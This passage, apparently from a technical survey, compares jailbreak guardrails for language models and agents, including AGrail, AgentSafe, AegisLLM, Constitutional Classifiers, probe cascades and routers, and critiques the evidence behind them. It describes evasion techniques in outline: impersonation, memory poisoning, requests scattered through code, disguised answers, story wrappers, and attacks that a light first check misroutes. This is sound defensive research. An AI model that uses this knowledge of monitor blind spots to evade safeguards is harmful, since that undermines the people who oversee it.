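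AGrail did better on Safe-OS, a test built by Luo and colleagues in which an action can be safe or harmful depending on what is already on the computer. A single Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 50% of harmless actions and let through 20% of the attacks that depended on the computer's state. With AGrail on the same model, the figures were 4.4% and 5%. But AGrail could also call a tool that inspects the computer, so the changing checklist may not explain all of the improvement. None of these tests used the kind of jailbreak that Leng and colleagues have in mind, where a user tricks a chatbot into writing something harmful.

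### AgentSafe's layers of permission

*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is even less like a jailbreak detector. It aims to protect a group of AI agents that exchange messages and hold private information. An attacker in such a group might pose as a manager to get a colleague's personal details, or fill another agent's memory with falsehoods.

One component, ThreatSieve, checks messages on their way between agents. Every agent has a permission level, and a message can pass only if the sender's level is at least as high as the recipient's. ThreatSieve also extracts the identities claimed in the message and rejects it if any are false.

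The other component, HierarCache, controls what agents store. It divides each agent's memory into one layer per security level, plus a junk layer. A message enters a layer only if the sender has the necessary permission and the text is similar enough to every criterion in a library of instructions. Otherwise it goes into the junk layer. Periodically, a language model reviews the stored messages and removes those it classifies as false. Its prompt includes the current contents of the junk layer, so earlier rejections can influence later reviews.

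AgentSafe's stored messages change in use, but its permission levels, criteria and similarity threshold stay as the designer set them. The complaint about identical questions therefore fits AgentSafe much better than AGrail. But it isn't clear that this is a weakness. An agent's access to the company's salaries should not depend on how it words the request, and if permissions could change in use, attackers would have a reason to try to change them.

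The complaint about learning has more support. Mao and colleagues put one attacker in a group with six other agents and recorded how many attacks the system stopped over 50 turns. In their data on social relationships, AgentSafe stopped 77.5% of attacks based on false identities at turn 5 and 45.8% at turn 50. Without AgentSafe, the figures were 30.9% and 23.1%. AgentSafe's performance fell less against attacks that confused levels of authorisation, from 85.9% at turn 5 to 82.5% at turn 50. AgentSafe clearly helped, but if its memory were learning to recognise false identities, one would expect it to stop more of those attacks over time. However, long conversations may become harder to defend for other reasons, and the undefended group also did worse over time.

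The table compares the two systems with AutoDefense and MAAG.

| Part | AutoDefense | AgentSafe | AGrail | MAAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Order of work | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, with tools when a check needs them | Fixed, with repeats when a reviewing agent finds a fault |
| Questions asked | Same for every answer | Set in advance | Depend on the action and change with the memory | Set in advance |
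| Memory | None | Messages and junk | Safety checks | Past attacks and harmless inputs |

AegisLLM, the third system that Leng and colleagues cite, also adapts to some extent. Hu and Hooi note that it optimises its agents' prompts automatically, although they still count it among the systems that retain nothing between interactions.

### The missing comparison

Leng and colleagues did not test MAAG against any of the three systems. The main experiment has five baselines:

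- a filter that rejects text which a language model finds improbable
- OpenAI's moderation service
- Llama Guard
- Self-Examination, another name for Self Defense
- GradSafe, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's gradients, the numbers used to adjust it in training

A sixth method, PARDEN, appears in a comparison of costs. None of the six is a multi-agent guardrail. MAAG's results may show that it detects more jailbreaks than these methods, but they are not evidence that static coordination limited AGrail, AgentSafe or AegisLLM.

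Testing this argument would require two guardrails that differ only in whether their roles or route depend on the input. Both would need to use the same models and the same memory, or no memory, and be tested on the same attacks at the same false positive rate. If a fixed guardrail without memory were compared with an adaptive one with memory, either difference could explain the result. The experiment with three versions of AGrail varies the memory and holds the roles constant, so it can show the effect of memory but not of adaptive coordination.

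### When learning from failures pays

Even the objection that fixed guardrails don't learn depends on what the attacks look like. Suppose 100 attacks arrive in five wrappers, 20 in each. A fixed guardrail misses every attack in two of the wrappers, so it allows 40 breaches. An adaptive guardrail starts with the same weaknesses but learns from the first breach in each wrapper to block every later attack in it, so it allows only 2.

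If all 100 attacks use different wrappers and the fixed guardrail again misses 40, the learning guardrail also misses 40, because it learns each rule only after the one attack that the rule could have stopped. The table includes two intermediate cases.

| Wrappers | Attacks in each | Wrappers missed | Breaches, fixed | Breaches, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 8 | 40 | 8 |
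| 50 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With perfect rules, learning prevents all of the fixed guardrail's breaches except one for each wrapper that the fixed guardrail misses. Hu and Hooi's main experiment, which used one attack family at a time, was close to the case in the top row. On Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after the first 20 requests.

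Real guardrails learn more gradually. To study how AGrail learns, Luo and colleagues filled its memory with irrelevant checks and gave it the same action repeatedly. The stored checks moved towards the right ones and settled after about four rounds. If a guardrail needed four breaches to learn each wrapper, it would allow 8 breaches in the top row of the table and 32 in the next, and it would prevent none in the other two.

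The guardrail must also detect its failures. If it detects each breach with probability d, and n attacks use the same wrapper, the expected number of breaches before it learns a perfect rule or the attacks run out is (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) ÷ d. With 20 attacks per wrapper and a 10% chance of detecting each breach, this comes to about 8.8, or nearly 18 for the two missed wrappers. The guardrail may learn nothing from some failures. In Hu and Hooi's system, an input that the first agent labels as benign cannot produce a new rule, even if the answer is harmful, so the wrappers that look most innocent are the hardest for it to learn.

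What a guardrail learns in one domain may also be of little use in another. Luo and colleagues tested AGrail on access to hospital records, using a memory it had built up on web tasks. Performance did not fall with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it dropped by 5.6% with GPT-4o. They present this as evidence that AGrail transfers well between domains, but they report no improvement from the old memory.

An operator can estimate the possible benefit by counting how many past breaches reused a wrapper that had already succeeded. In the example, 38 of the 40 breaches did so when there were five wrappers, and none did when there were 100.

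## Keeping the guardrail fixed in use and updating it between releases

Operators can stop a wrapper from succeeding again without giving the guardrail a memory. They can study the breach, change the guardrail and release a new version, which stays the same until the next release.

Uber updates the guardrail for its customer-facing AI agents only between releases, as Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Persona Guardrail*. A new attack or a wrongly blocked request can start an investigation, but the rules change only when a person approves a new version. Pal and colleagues call the system adaptive because its rules change over time, even though they stay fixed while it is in use.

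### Reasons to wait for a release

A test result describes the version tested. If a guardrail rewrites its memory after every input, users on Thursday get a different version from the one that passed the test on Monday. Its behaviour depends on the inputs it received in between, just as AGrail's accuracy depended on the order of its tasks.

Operators can also try out a fixed version before it blocks anything. At Uber, a new set of rules goes through these stages:

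1. The team tests it on clear-cut cases, on attacks and borderline cases, and on a sample of real traffic.
2. A reviewer approves or rejects it.
3. It runs in "shadow mode", judging live traffic without affecting users, while the team examines its disagreements with the current version.
4. It starts blocking a limited share of traffic, and then all of it. If something goes wrong, the team restores the previous version.

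When Pal and colleagues test a change, they exclude the examples that prompted it, near-copies of those examples, and other attacks from the same campaign. Otherwise, a rule that fitted only one attack could seem to work on all attacks of that type.

Another reason to keep the guardrail fixed in use is that users can't write to it. An attacker may be able to plant an entry in a memory that updates itself, but they would have to mislead a reviewer to change a rule at Uber. Poisoned feedback is still a risk, and Uber limits how many examples can come from one source.

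Faults are also easier to trace in a fixed guardrail. Uber records the version of the rules used for each decision, so an investigator can look up which rules applied. If the guardrail learned during use, the investigator would need a copy of its memory from the moment of the mistake.

### Revising prompts through test attacks

*Adversarial-Test-Driven Multi-Agent LLM Defense* applies this approach to AutoDefense's three roles. The paper calls its framework "self-evolving", but the changes happen in rounds of testing that end with a finished set of prompts. Each round works as follows:

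1. An attack agent reads the guardrail's current prompts and a record of earlier attempts, and writes new jailbreaks. The record includes the guardrail agents' reasoning, which a real attacker would rarely see.
2. The protected model answers the jailbreaks, and the three agents judge its answers.
3. The framework collects the harmful answers that the judge approved, and measures the FPR on harmless examples.
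4. An optimisation agent reads the failures and rewrites the prompts. It might tell the intention analyser, for instance, that hate speech is still harmful when the answer presents it as an example.
5. The framework keeps the new prompts only if they do not increase α × ASR + (1 − α) × FPR, where α sets the importance of stopping attacks.

Suppose new prompts lower the ASR from 10% to 6% but raise the FPR from 4% to 7%. With α at 0.5, the score falls from 7 to 6.5, so the framework keeps the new prompts. With α at 0.25, the score rises from 5.5 to 6.75, so the framework rejects them.

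The rounds end when the attack agent finds no more failures and the FPR is low enough, or after a set number of rounds. The prompts then stay fixed, as the roles and their order have been throughout.

The paper reports an attack success rate of 7.82%, against 7.95% for AutoDefense, a difference of two or three attacks out of 1,950. AutoDefense's figure is identical to the one Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, so the paper probably compares a new run with an old one.

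A second analysis shows a much larger improvement, but its figures are hard to reconcile with the first set.

| Version | ASR, main results | Harmful answers approved, second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 7.95% | 65.28% |
| Test attacks, but no rewriting | 8.04% | 43.54% |
| Rewriting, but no new test attacks | 10.13% | 52.00% |
| Test attacks and rewriting | 7.82% | 42.62% |

The paper attributes the gap between the columns to different evaluation scopes, yet both results come from the same wrapper and the same questions. Part of the gap could arise if the second analysis counted harmless answers as harmful. In the 2024 test, 863 of the 1,950 answers (about 44%) were harmless. The version with the original prompts approved 1,273 answers. If the share of harmless answers was the same, at least 410 of those were harmful, which gives an ASR of at least 21%.

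The version in the second row of the table is also puzzling because it accounts for almost all of the improvement in the second analysis, even though test attacks can't improve a guardrail if nobody rewrites its prompts. The version in the third row revises the prompts using past attacks, which is closest to what an operator does after a breach, but it made the guardrail worse in the main results.

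The paper reports a statistical test showing that the improvement in the second analysis is very unlikely to be chance. However, a guardrail that had only become stricter would pass the same test, and the paper gives no FPR for these four versions. It does report an FPR in a separate comparison on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, but the error margins imply that each model was tested on only 12 harmful and 12 harmless cases. In that comparison, three agents let through the same number of attacks as a single judge. They blocked fewer harmless cases with GPT-3.5 (one instead of five) and more with GPT-4.1 (three instead of two).

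### One guard for many agents

Uber's guardrail protects multiple agents but is itself a single language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which checks each request and each answer and replies "allow" or "block". Each agent has its own lists of what users may ask and what it may answer, so a ride-booking assistant can refuse to give medical advice. All the agents share a central list of known attack patterns.

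Pal and colleagues tested this design on messages for four fictional agents that handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Some of the harmless messages were out of scope, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.

| What the guard receives | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
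| List of permitted uses | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Revised list of permitted uses | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden uses | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised permitted list and forbidden list | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

Most of the improvement came from recognising requests outside an agent's job. The guard already blocked most attacks when it had only a general description. The test also favours the lists of permitted uses, because Pal and colleagues used the same lists to decide which messages the guard should block.

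They then tested the effect of updates directly by dividing the messages into three parts, revising the list twice, and testing each version on a part that had not influenced it. The share of attacks and out-of-scope messages that got through fell from 11.5% to 5.1% and then to 2.7%. This is good evidence that operators can improve a guardrail by editing text, without retraining the model. But the three parts contained similar messages, many of them built from the same templates, so the result is weak evidence of how well the guardrail would handle wrappers nobody had anticipated.

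The case for the central list is weaker. Pal and colleagues write that a pattern added once takes effect for every agent, but they report no experiment in which an attack on one agent improved protection for another. In their benchmark, adding a forbidden list stopped a few more attacks but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked. They also don't say whether a new central pattern is tested separately for each agent. A pattern that blocks "ignore my previous instructions" might suit a banking assistant but annoy a customer who has just changed a travel booking.

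They also state that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%, but give no counts behind these figures. In an earlier test for one production agent, the model Uber chose approved 15% of general attacks. Smaller models approved fewer attacks but blocked far more legitimate requests.

The speed measurements are more detailed. On one accelerator chip, the median check by Uber's guard took 19 to 25 milliseconds, depending on the load. AutoDefense's checks took seconds, but its agents wrote out their reasoning, which Uber's guard does not do.

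### What automatic tuning can find

An operator who can't retrain a model can still adjust a guardrail's settings. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) used a program to choose the settings for a guardrail protecting Mistral-7B-Instruct. The settings were four optional safety instructions and a choice of three filter modes, which give 2⁴ × 3 = 48 combinations.

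Abdulkadir first tested every combination of settings on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests. Optuna, a standard search program, then tried 24 combinations on ten prompts of each kind, using the results so far to choose what to try next. Abdulkadir retested the best five on all the prompts. The search found settings about as good as the best from the full test, in roughly an eighth of the time. An operator could use such a search to retune a guardrail soon after a new attack.

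But the program can only choose among the options it has. The jailbreak ASR was 98% without a guardrail and between 88% and 100% in all 48 combinations of settings, so no combination would have lowered it much.

The program also depends on its measure of success. Abdulkadir used the same classifier to filter answers and to judge the results, and acknowledges that the filter and the judge would share any blind spots. The problem may be worse, because the classifier reads the user's prompt as well as the answer. In the "mild" mode, the filter substituted a stock refusal for every answer that the classifier considered at least 50% likely to be harmful, yet the jailbreak ASR stayed at about 90%. If the judge used the same 50% threshold, all the answers it counted as successful jailbreaks were stock refusals, counted because the prompts looked harmful. A search based on that measure could easily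 pick the wrong settings.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers instead of a team of agents. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Developers write a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. They use it to generate training examples for two classifiers, one that checks inputs and one that checks outputs. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

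According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computation and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long piece of code and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that saw only the answer could miss the meaning, and so could AutoDefense's agents, which don't see the prompt.

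Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they then added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations.

They paid people to attack each version by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

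| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Added computation, relative to first row | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two-stage check with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all eight questions. Anthropic estimates that the guardrail adds about 1% to the computation for one of its larger models. The results are strong for a guardrail without agents in separate roles, but they cover a much narrower range of harm than AutoDefense's 13 categories.

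There is only weak evidence that the final version is harder to break than the one before it. If attackers found vulnerabilities in it at the same rate as in the two-stage check without the probe, 198,000 attempts would produce one or none almost half the time. Even at the rate for the oldest version in the table, this would happen about 12% of the time. The protected models and the rewards for attackers also changed between rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage check without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

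The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline, and is much less clear than the reduction in computation. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. From that baseline, the drop is about 32%.

### From breach to update

The main objection to this approach is the delay. After the first breach, a wrapper keeps working until the operators notice it, prepare a fix, test it and release it. If r attacks succeed each day, the number of breaches is roughly

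r × (days until someone notices + days until the update)

Suppose 20 attacks succeed each day, the operator notices after 10 days, and the update takes another 14. A fixed guardrail would allow 480 breaches, while one that learned a perfect rule as soon as the operator noticed would allow 200. If the operator noticed after one day, the fixed guardrail would allow 300 and the learning one 20. Learning in use therefore prevents a larger share of breaches when they are detected sooner.

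Researchers proposed rapid response in 2024 to shorten the second part of the delay. Developers retrain or adjust a filter using only a few examples of a new attack. They can have a language model write variations on the examples to get enough training data.

In 2026, Anthropic retrained a classifier after a report described a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The figure does not cover other techniques. Anthropic also says that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

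*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an update that took "several weeks" of rewriting the constitution, consulting experts, retraining the classifier and checking the result. The update was meant to reduce false positives, so its length doesn't measure the time from breach to fix. Pal and colleagues report how many milliseconds each check takes at Uber, but not how long an update takes.

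The biology update also shows how an operator can limit risk while it prepares an update. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. It later narrowed the restriction, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Until then, people with harmless questions about lab results or symptoms got the weaker model.

An operator could respond to a breach in the same way, by blocking a whole topic until the fix is ready. This is harder when the attack is a new way of framing requests that works for any topic. Blocking every request for a story would stop a jailbreak that uses fiction, but it would also block novelists who want help with their work.

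For the most dangerous information, a single breach may be enough to cause serious harm. Neither a quick update nor a guardrail that learns from its failures can undo that harm, so the operator has to find weaknesses before attackers do. Cunningham and colleagues say this still requires regular testing by people. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could create jailbreaks even when the classifier itself worked.

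## Sending different inputs to different checks

Anthropic's two-stage guardrail, in which only suspicious exchanges go on to the stronger classifier, is a simple case of dynamic routing. A router decides which agents handle an input, in what order, and when to stop. Routers differ in how they make the choice:

- **Fixed branches:** the designer lays out a few paths in advance, and the router sorts each input into one of them.
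- **Learned choice:** developers train the router on examples that show which agent or model each input needs.
- **Choice guided by memory:** the router also consults records, either of what other agents have found out about the same input or of earlier inputs.

### AegisLLM's two branches

*AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the three guardrails that Leng and colleagues call static, yet it has two branches and a loop. It divides the work among four agents. An orchestrator sorts queries into safe and unsafe. The responder, the protected model, answers the safe ones, and a deflector refuses the others. An evaluator checks the responder's answers. AutoDefense, by contrast, sends every answer through the same agents in the same order.

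Cai and colleagues illustrate the loop with a question about how to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident:

1. The orchestrator classifies the question as safe and sends it to the responder.
2. The responder explains the Cyber Kill Chain, a well-known description of the stages of an attack.
3. The evaluator reads the question and the answer, decides that the answer reveals restricted information, and sends the case back to the orchestrator.
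4. The orchestrator takes the evaluator's objection into account and sends the question to the deflector, which refuses.

The loop gives the guardrail a second chance to catch a harmful query that looks innocent, but it can also block harmless answers. For example, security teams use the Cyber Kill Chain to plan their defences, so many users would call a refusal to discuss it a false positive.

### Tuning before use

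Cai and colleagues tune the agents' prompts automatically with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, although they describe the process as reinforcement learning. To tune the orchestrator, a program runs the current prompt on a batch of labelled queries and scores it by how many the orchestrator classifies correctly. The program then changes the prompt's instructions or worked examples and tries again.

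For the jailbreak tests, the labelled queries were 50 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT test set and 50 from PHTest that look harmful but are not. For the tests on dangerous knowledge, they were 50 questions from WMDP, which covers biological, chemical and cybersecurity hazards, and 50 from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Cai and colleagues used 20 queries from each set of 100 for training and 80 for comparing prompts. They tuned the orchestrator for both sets of tests and the evaluator only for jailbreaks.

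All of this happens before the guardrail goes into use. Of the five parts that can change, only the route varies during use, despite the paper's claim of "real-time adaptability", and the route follows the same rule for every input. The instructions change between releases, the roles and model weights stay the same, and AegisLLM has no memory of earlier inputs.

Cai and colleagues also took their tuning data from the test sets they then used to measure performance, so the results may look better than they would elsewhere. Every unsafe example came from one collection and every safe example from another, so a prompt could score well partly because the two collections differ in style.

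### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

StrongREJECT scores answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful ones. Cai and colleagues compared several ways of defending Llama-3-8B, a small open model:

| Defence | StrongREJECT score | PHTest requests fully answered | PHTest requests fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 85.8% | 7.1% |
| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 88.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.039 | 80.2% | 13.9% |
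| Self-Examination | 0.030 | 49.0% | 46.0% |
| Self-Reminders (adds a safety reminder to the prompt) | 0.015 | 32.6% | 55.7% |

AegisLLM halved the score and refused harmless requests hardly more often than the undefended model did. Two of the other defences stopped more harm but refused about half of the harmless requests. The undefended model's score was already low, so no defence could lower it much.

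Another experiment comes closer to testing new wrappers. Cai and colleagues chose the 15 attacks that worked best on the undefended model, tuned AegisLLM on some of them using five examples of each, and tested it on all 15.

| Attacks used in tuning | Attacks refused | Harmless PHTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.7% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 73.0% | 10.3% |

The rate in the top row covers five familiar attacks and ten unfamiliar ones. If AegisLLM refused the familiar ones 73% of the time and each attack counted equally, it refused the unfamiliar ones about 55% of the time. Some of what it learned may therefore carry over to new wrappers. But we can't tell how much the tuning contributed without a refusal rate for the untuned system on these attacks.

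### Withholding dangerous knowledge

The WMDP questions test whether a system can hide what its model knows about dangerous subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25% right on average. Llama-3-8B alone answered 47.2% of the cybersecurity questions, 70.8% of the biology questions and 51.0% of the chemistry questions correctly. With AegisLLM, those figures fell to 24.4%, 25.4% and 27.2%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.1% to 58.4%.

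Cai and colleagues call this "unlearning", although the model still has the knowledge. When the orchestrator flags a multiple-choice question, the deflector picks an option at random, so the accuracy on flagged questions is bound to be near 25%. The test mainly measures how well the orchestrator recognises a topic, and the share of questions it flags shows this more directly:

| Model | WMDP questions flagged, before and after tuning | MMLU questions flagged, before and after tuning |
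|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0% → 97.9% | 5.4% → 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.5% → 93.5% | 12.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.7% → 95.2% | 2.9% → 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% → 89.6% | 3.7% → 4.9% |

Tuning helped all four models flag dangerous questions, and two of them also flagged fewer general questions. The roles and branches stayed the same, so the improvement came from the instructions. But the WMDP questions are plainly worded, and a plain question about a pathogen is much easier to recognise than one hidden in a story.

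### What a light first check saves and misses

In AegisLLM, the evaluator still checks queries that the orchestrator lets through. Many other routers are designed to avoid such a second check because it takes a lot of compute.

Suppose a light check uses 1 unit of compute and a full check uses 20. A guardrail that runs the light check on 1,000 inputs and sends 100 of them on to the full check uses 1,000 × 1 + 100 × 20 = 3,000 units. Running the full check on every input would use 20,000.

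Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 inputs are attacks. The router sends 30 of them to the full check and lets the other 20 through. If the full check catches 90% of the attacks it receives, the guardrail catches 27, whereas running the full check on every input would have caught 45. Even a perfect full check would catch only 30 with this router. A jailbreak in a new wrapper that the router classifies as harmless never reaches the full check.

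The operator can lower the threshold for sending inputs to the full check. If the router sent on 300 inputs, including 45 of the attacks, usage would rise to 7,000 units and the guardrail would catch about 40 attacks. Routing can also reduce the number of harmless inputs that are wrongly blocked. If the full check wrongly blocks 4% of the harmless inputs it sees, it would block 38 if it saw all 950. At the original threshold, it would see only 70 and block about 3, provided those 70 are no harder to judge than the rest.

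Cunningham and colleagues set a low threshold for the light classifier in Anthropic's two-stage check, so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. At that threshold, it sent about 10% of traffic to the stronger classifier. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier it replaced. A more efficient version of the stronger classifier accounted for a threefold reduction, and routing and the other changes accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

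In the final version, a probe that uses almost no compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The probe's score also counts for slightly more than half of the final verdict on those exchanges. The probe and the stronger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they can outperform the stronger classifier alone. This is impossible in the worked example, because the light check there only decides what to send on.

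### Asking the large model only when unsure

A router can also let the light check both allow and block prompts when the case is clear. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that does this to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using a probe as the light check. The guardrail allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and blocks it if the score is above an upper threshold. A large language model judges only the prompts in between.

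This arrangement used the large model for less than 10% of prompts and made fewer errors than the large model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error margins are wide, and the error measure counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Probes tested by themselves can miss many attacks when inputs change. One probe, trained on short prompts, missed 87.9% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while the large model Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1%. A redesigned probe missed 3.0% of these attacks, but it missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. With two thresholds, the guardrail would send some of these missed attacks to another check, but it would still allow any that the probe confidently rated as harmless.

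*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) presents a chain of three classifiers, each needing more compute than the last. It lists "confident miscalibration" among the failures specific to safety. A classifier with this fault gives wrong verdicts with high confidence, so a router that relies on its confidence gets no signal that the input needs another check.

### Learning when the larger guard will do better

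Another reason uncertainty is a poor guide is that a small guard may be unsure about an input that the large guard would also get wrong, so the extra check is wasted. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a router to predict when a larger guard will correct a smaller one.

The router is trained on labelled examples that both guards have classified. An example is marked as "hard" if the small guard is wrong and the large one is right. In one hard example, a user asked about the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small guard classified the exchange as harmful, while the large one correctly classified it as safe. The router learns to identify hard examples from the small guard's internal activations, and it stays fixed after training.

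Lee and colleagues measure accuracy by the F1 score, 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful and R is the share of harmful exchanges that the guard flags. On the test set WildGuardMix, the small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.67 and the large version scored 0.71. A perfect router between the two would have scored 0.81 and used the large guard for 5.09% of inputs. It would beat the large guard because the small guard is sometimes right where the large one is wrong.

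The real router falls well short of a perfect one. Its F1 score for identifying hard examples averaged 0.50 over six test sets, compared with 0.35 for a router that relied on the small guard's uncertainty. The combined system performed about as well as the large guard alone, with less delay, but a perfect router would also make it much more accurate.

The mathematics shows why a new wrapper is a problem. Lee and colleagues prove that

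expected loss with the router ≤ expected loss with a perfect router + M × √(probability that the router chooses wrongly)

where M measures how much the two guards' losses differ. The probability depends on which inputs arrive. A router may rarely choose wrongly on inputs like its training data and often choose wrongly on a wrapper it has never seen, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its performance depends heavily on how representative the training data are. In their jailbreak tests, the router used the large guard most often for PAP, an attack that relies on persuasion. It did so less often for GCG, an older attack, perhaps because the small guard had already seen many examples of it in training.

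The savings also depend on the traffic. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a very small classifier with an 8-billion-parameter guard. On the PolyGuard moderation test, sending 43% of prompts to the larger guard gave an F1 score of 77.4 out of 100, and sending 62% gave 81.1. Anthropic's figures of 5.5% and 10% come from real traffic, where almost everything is harmless.

### Choosing among specialists

Routers can also choose between guards with different expertise. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, which has five small specialists, one each for AI agents' actions, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router can send a conversation to one specialist, several or none. If it chooses none, RouteGuard allows the conversation. Otherwise, it flags the conversation if any chosen specialist finds a violation.

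This design answers the complaint that a fixed guardrail asks the same questions about everything. Mo and colleagues compared it with single guards trained on the same data, using F1 scores out of 100:

| Test data | Task | Best single guard | RouteGuard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | Detecting harm | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| Same sources as training | Naming the category | 71.8 | 72.2 |
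| New sources | Detecting harm | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| New sources | Naming the category | 46.4 | 53.0 |

RouteGuard was clearly better at naming the type of harm in data from new sources but hardly better at detecting harm, which matters more if the guardrail's job is to block it. It also isn't designed to save computation, since the router in this version has 8 billion parameters and each specialist has only 0.6 billion.

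When a new kind of threat appears, developers can train another specialist and update the router without changing the existing specialists. This is easier than retraining everything, but it still happens between releases, after someone has recognised the threat and collected examples.

A related study suggests that routers in general may be less useful on unfamiliar requests than they appear. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examined routers that choose which model answers a request, rather than which guard checks it, and compared them with the single model that had been safest on the training data. On request categories absent from training, the median difference in harm was zero, and in 82% to 91% of the model pools tested, the router picked that model every time.

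### Letting a memory guide the choice

RouteGuard's router makes its choice before any specialist has looked at the conversation. Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning What to Retain*, describe a system, Gated-Memory Routing, that chooses one agent at a time and uses what the earlier agents found. Given a maths problem, for example, it works as follows:

1. The router chooses a role, such as critic or programmer, from 26 descriptions, and one of five language models to play it.
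2. A retrieval gate selects the stored notes that this agent should see.
3. The agent does its part of the work.
4. A write gate stores the result if it is relevant and does not repeat an earlier note.
5. A controller decides whether to stop or to call another agent, up to a limit of six. At the end, a language model combines the notes into an answer.

In Rajib and colleagues' system, the roles and route both depend on the input and on progress so far. This is much closer to adaptive coordination than anything in AegisLLM. They train the router by rewarding correct answers and penalising cost, without changing the language models.

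On five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the system averaged 77.73%, 2.44 points more than the strongest baseline, which also chose its agents step by step. The best fixed arrangement averaged 75.14%. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, a fixed chain of agents scored 82.66%, higher than the system's 79.60%. Rajib and colleagues suggest that these problems are too uniform for flexible routing to help much.

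They also removed parts of the system one at a time. On GSM-Hard, a set of maths problems, choosing roles at random lowered accuracy from 70.55% to 68.37%, while choosing models at random lowered it to 56.53%. This comparison exaggerates how much the choice of model matters, because the pool included some much weaker models, but AutoDefense's results also suggested that it matters more than the choice of roles.

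None of these experiments tested safety. The problems had answers that a program could check, and none were written to mislead the router. A guardrail would need labelled attacks to train on, and Rajib and colleagues note that open-ended tasks would require a different source of feedback. Early stopping saved a great deal of computation in their tests, but a guardrail would need to use it with particular care, because a jailbreak that produced a few reassuring notes might end the check before an agent more likely to flag it had run.

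The memory also lasts for only one problem, so the system would start from nothing when the same attack came back. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a system that keeps records for longer, G-Memory, which stores the histories of groups of agents, retrieves the parts relevant to a new task and gives each agent a version suited to its role. A guardrail built this way could use its records of a past attack to decide what each agent sees next time, even if the agents and their order stayed the same.

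## Memory of past attacks stored as model activations

MAAG, which Leng and colleagues proposed as a remedy for static coordination, keeps records of past prompts for as long as it is in use. It uses them to check whether a new prompt resembles an old attack, not to choose agents. The check compares the prompts' activations, which are the numbers a language model computes while processing them, rather than their wording.

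### What a hidden state records

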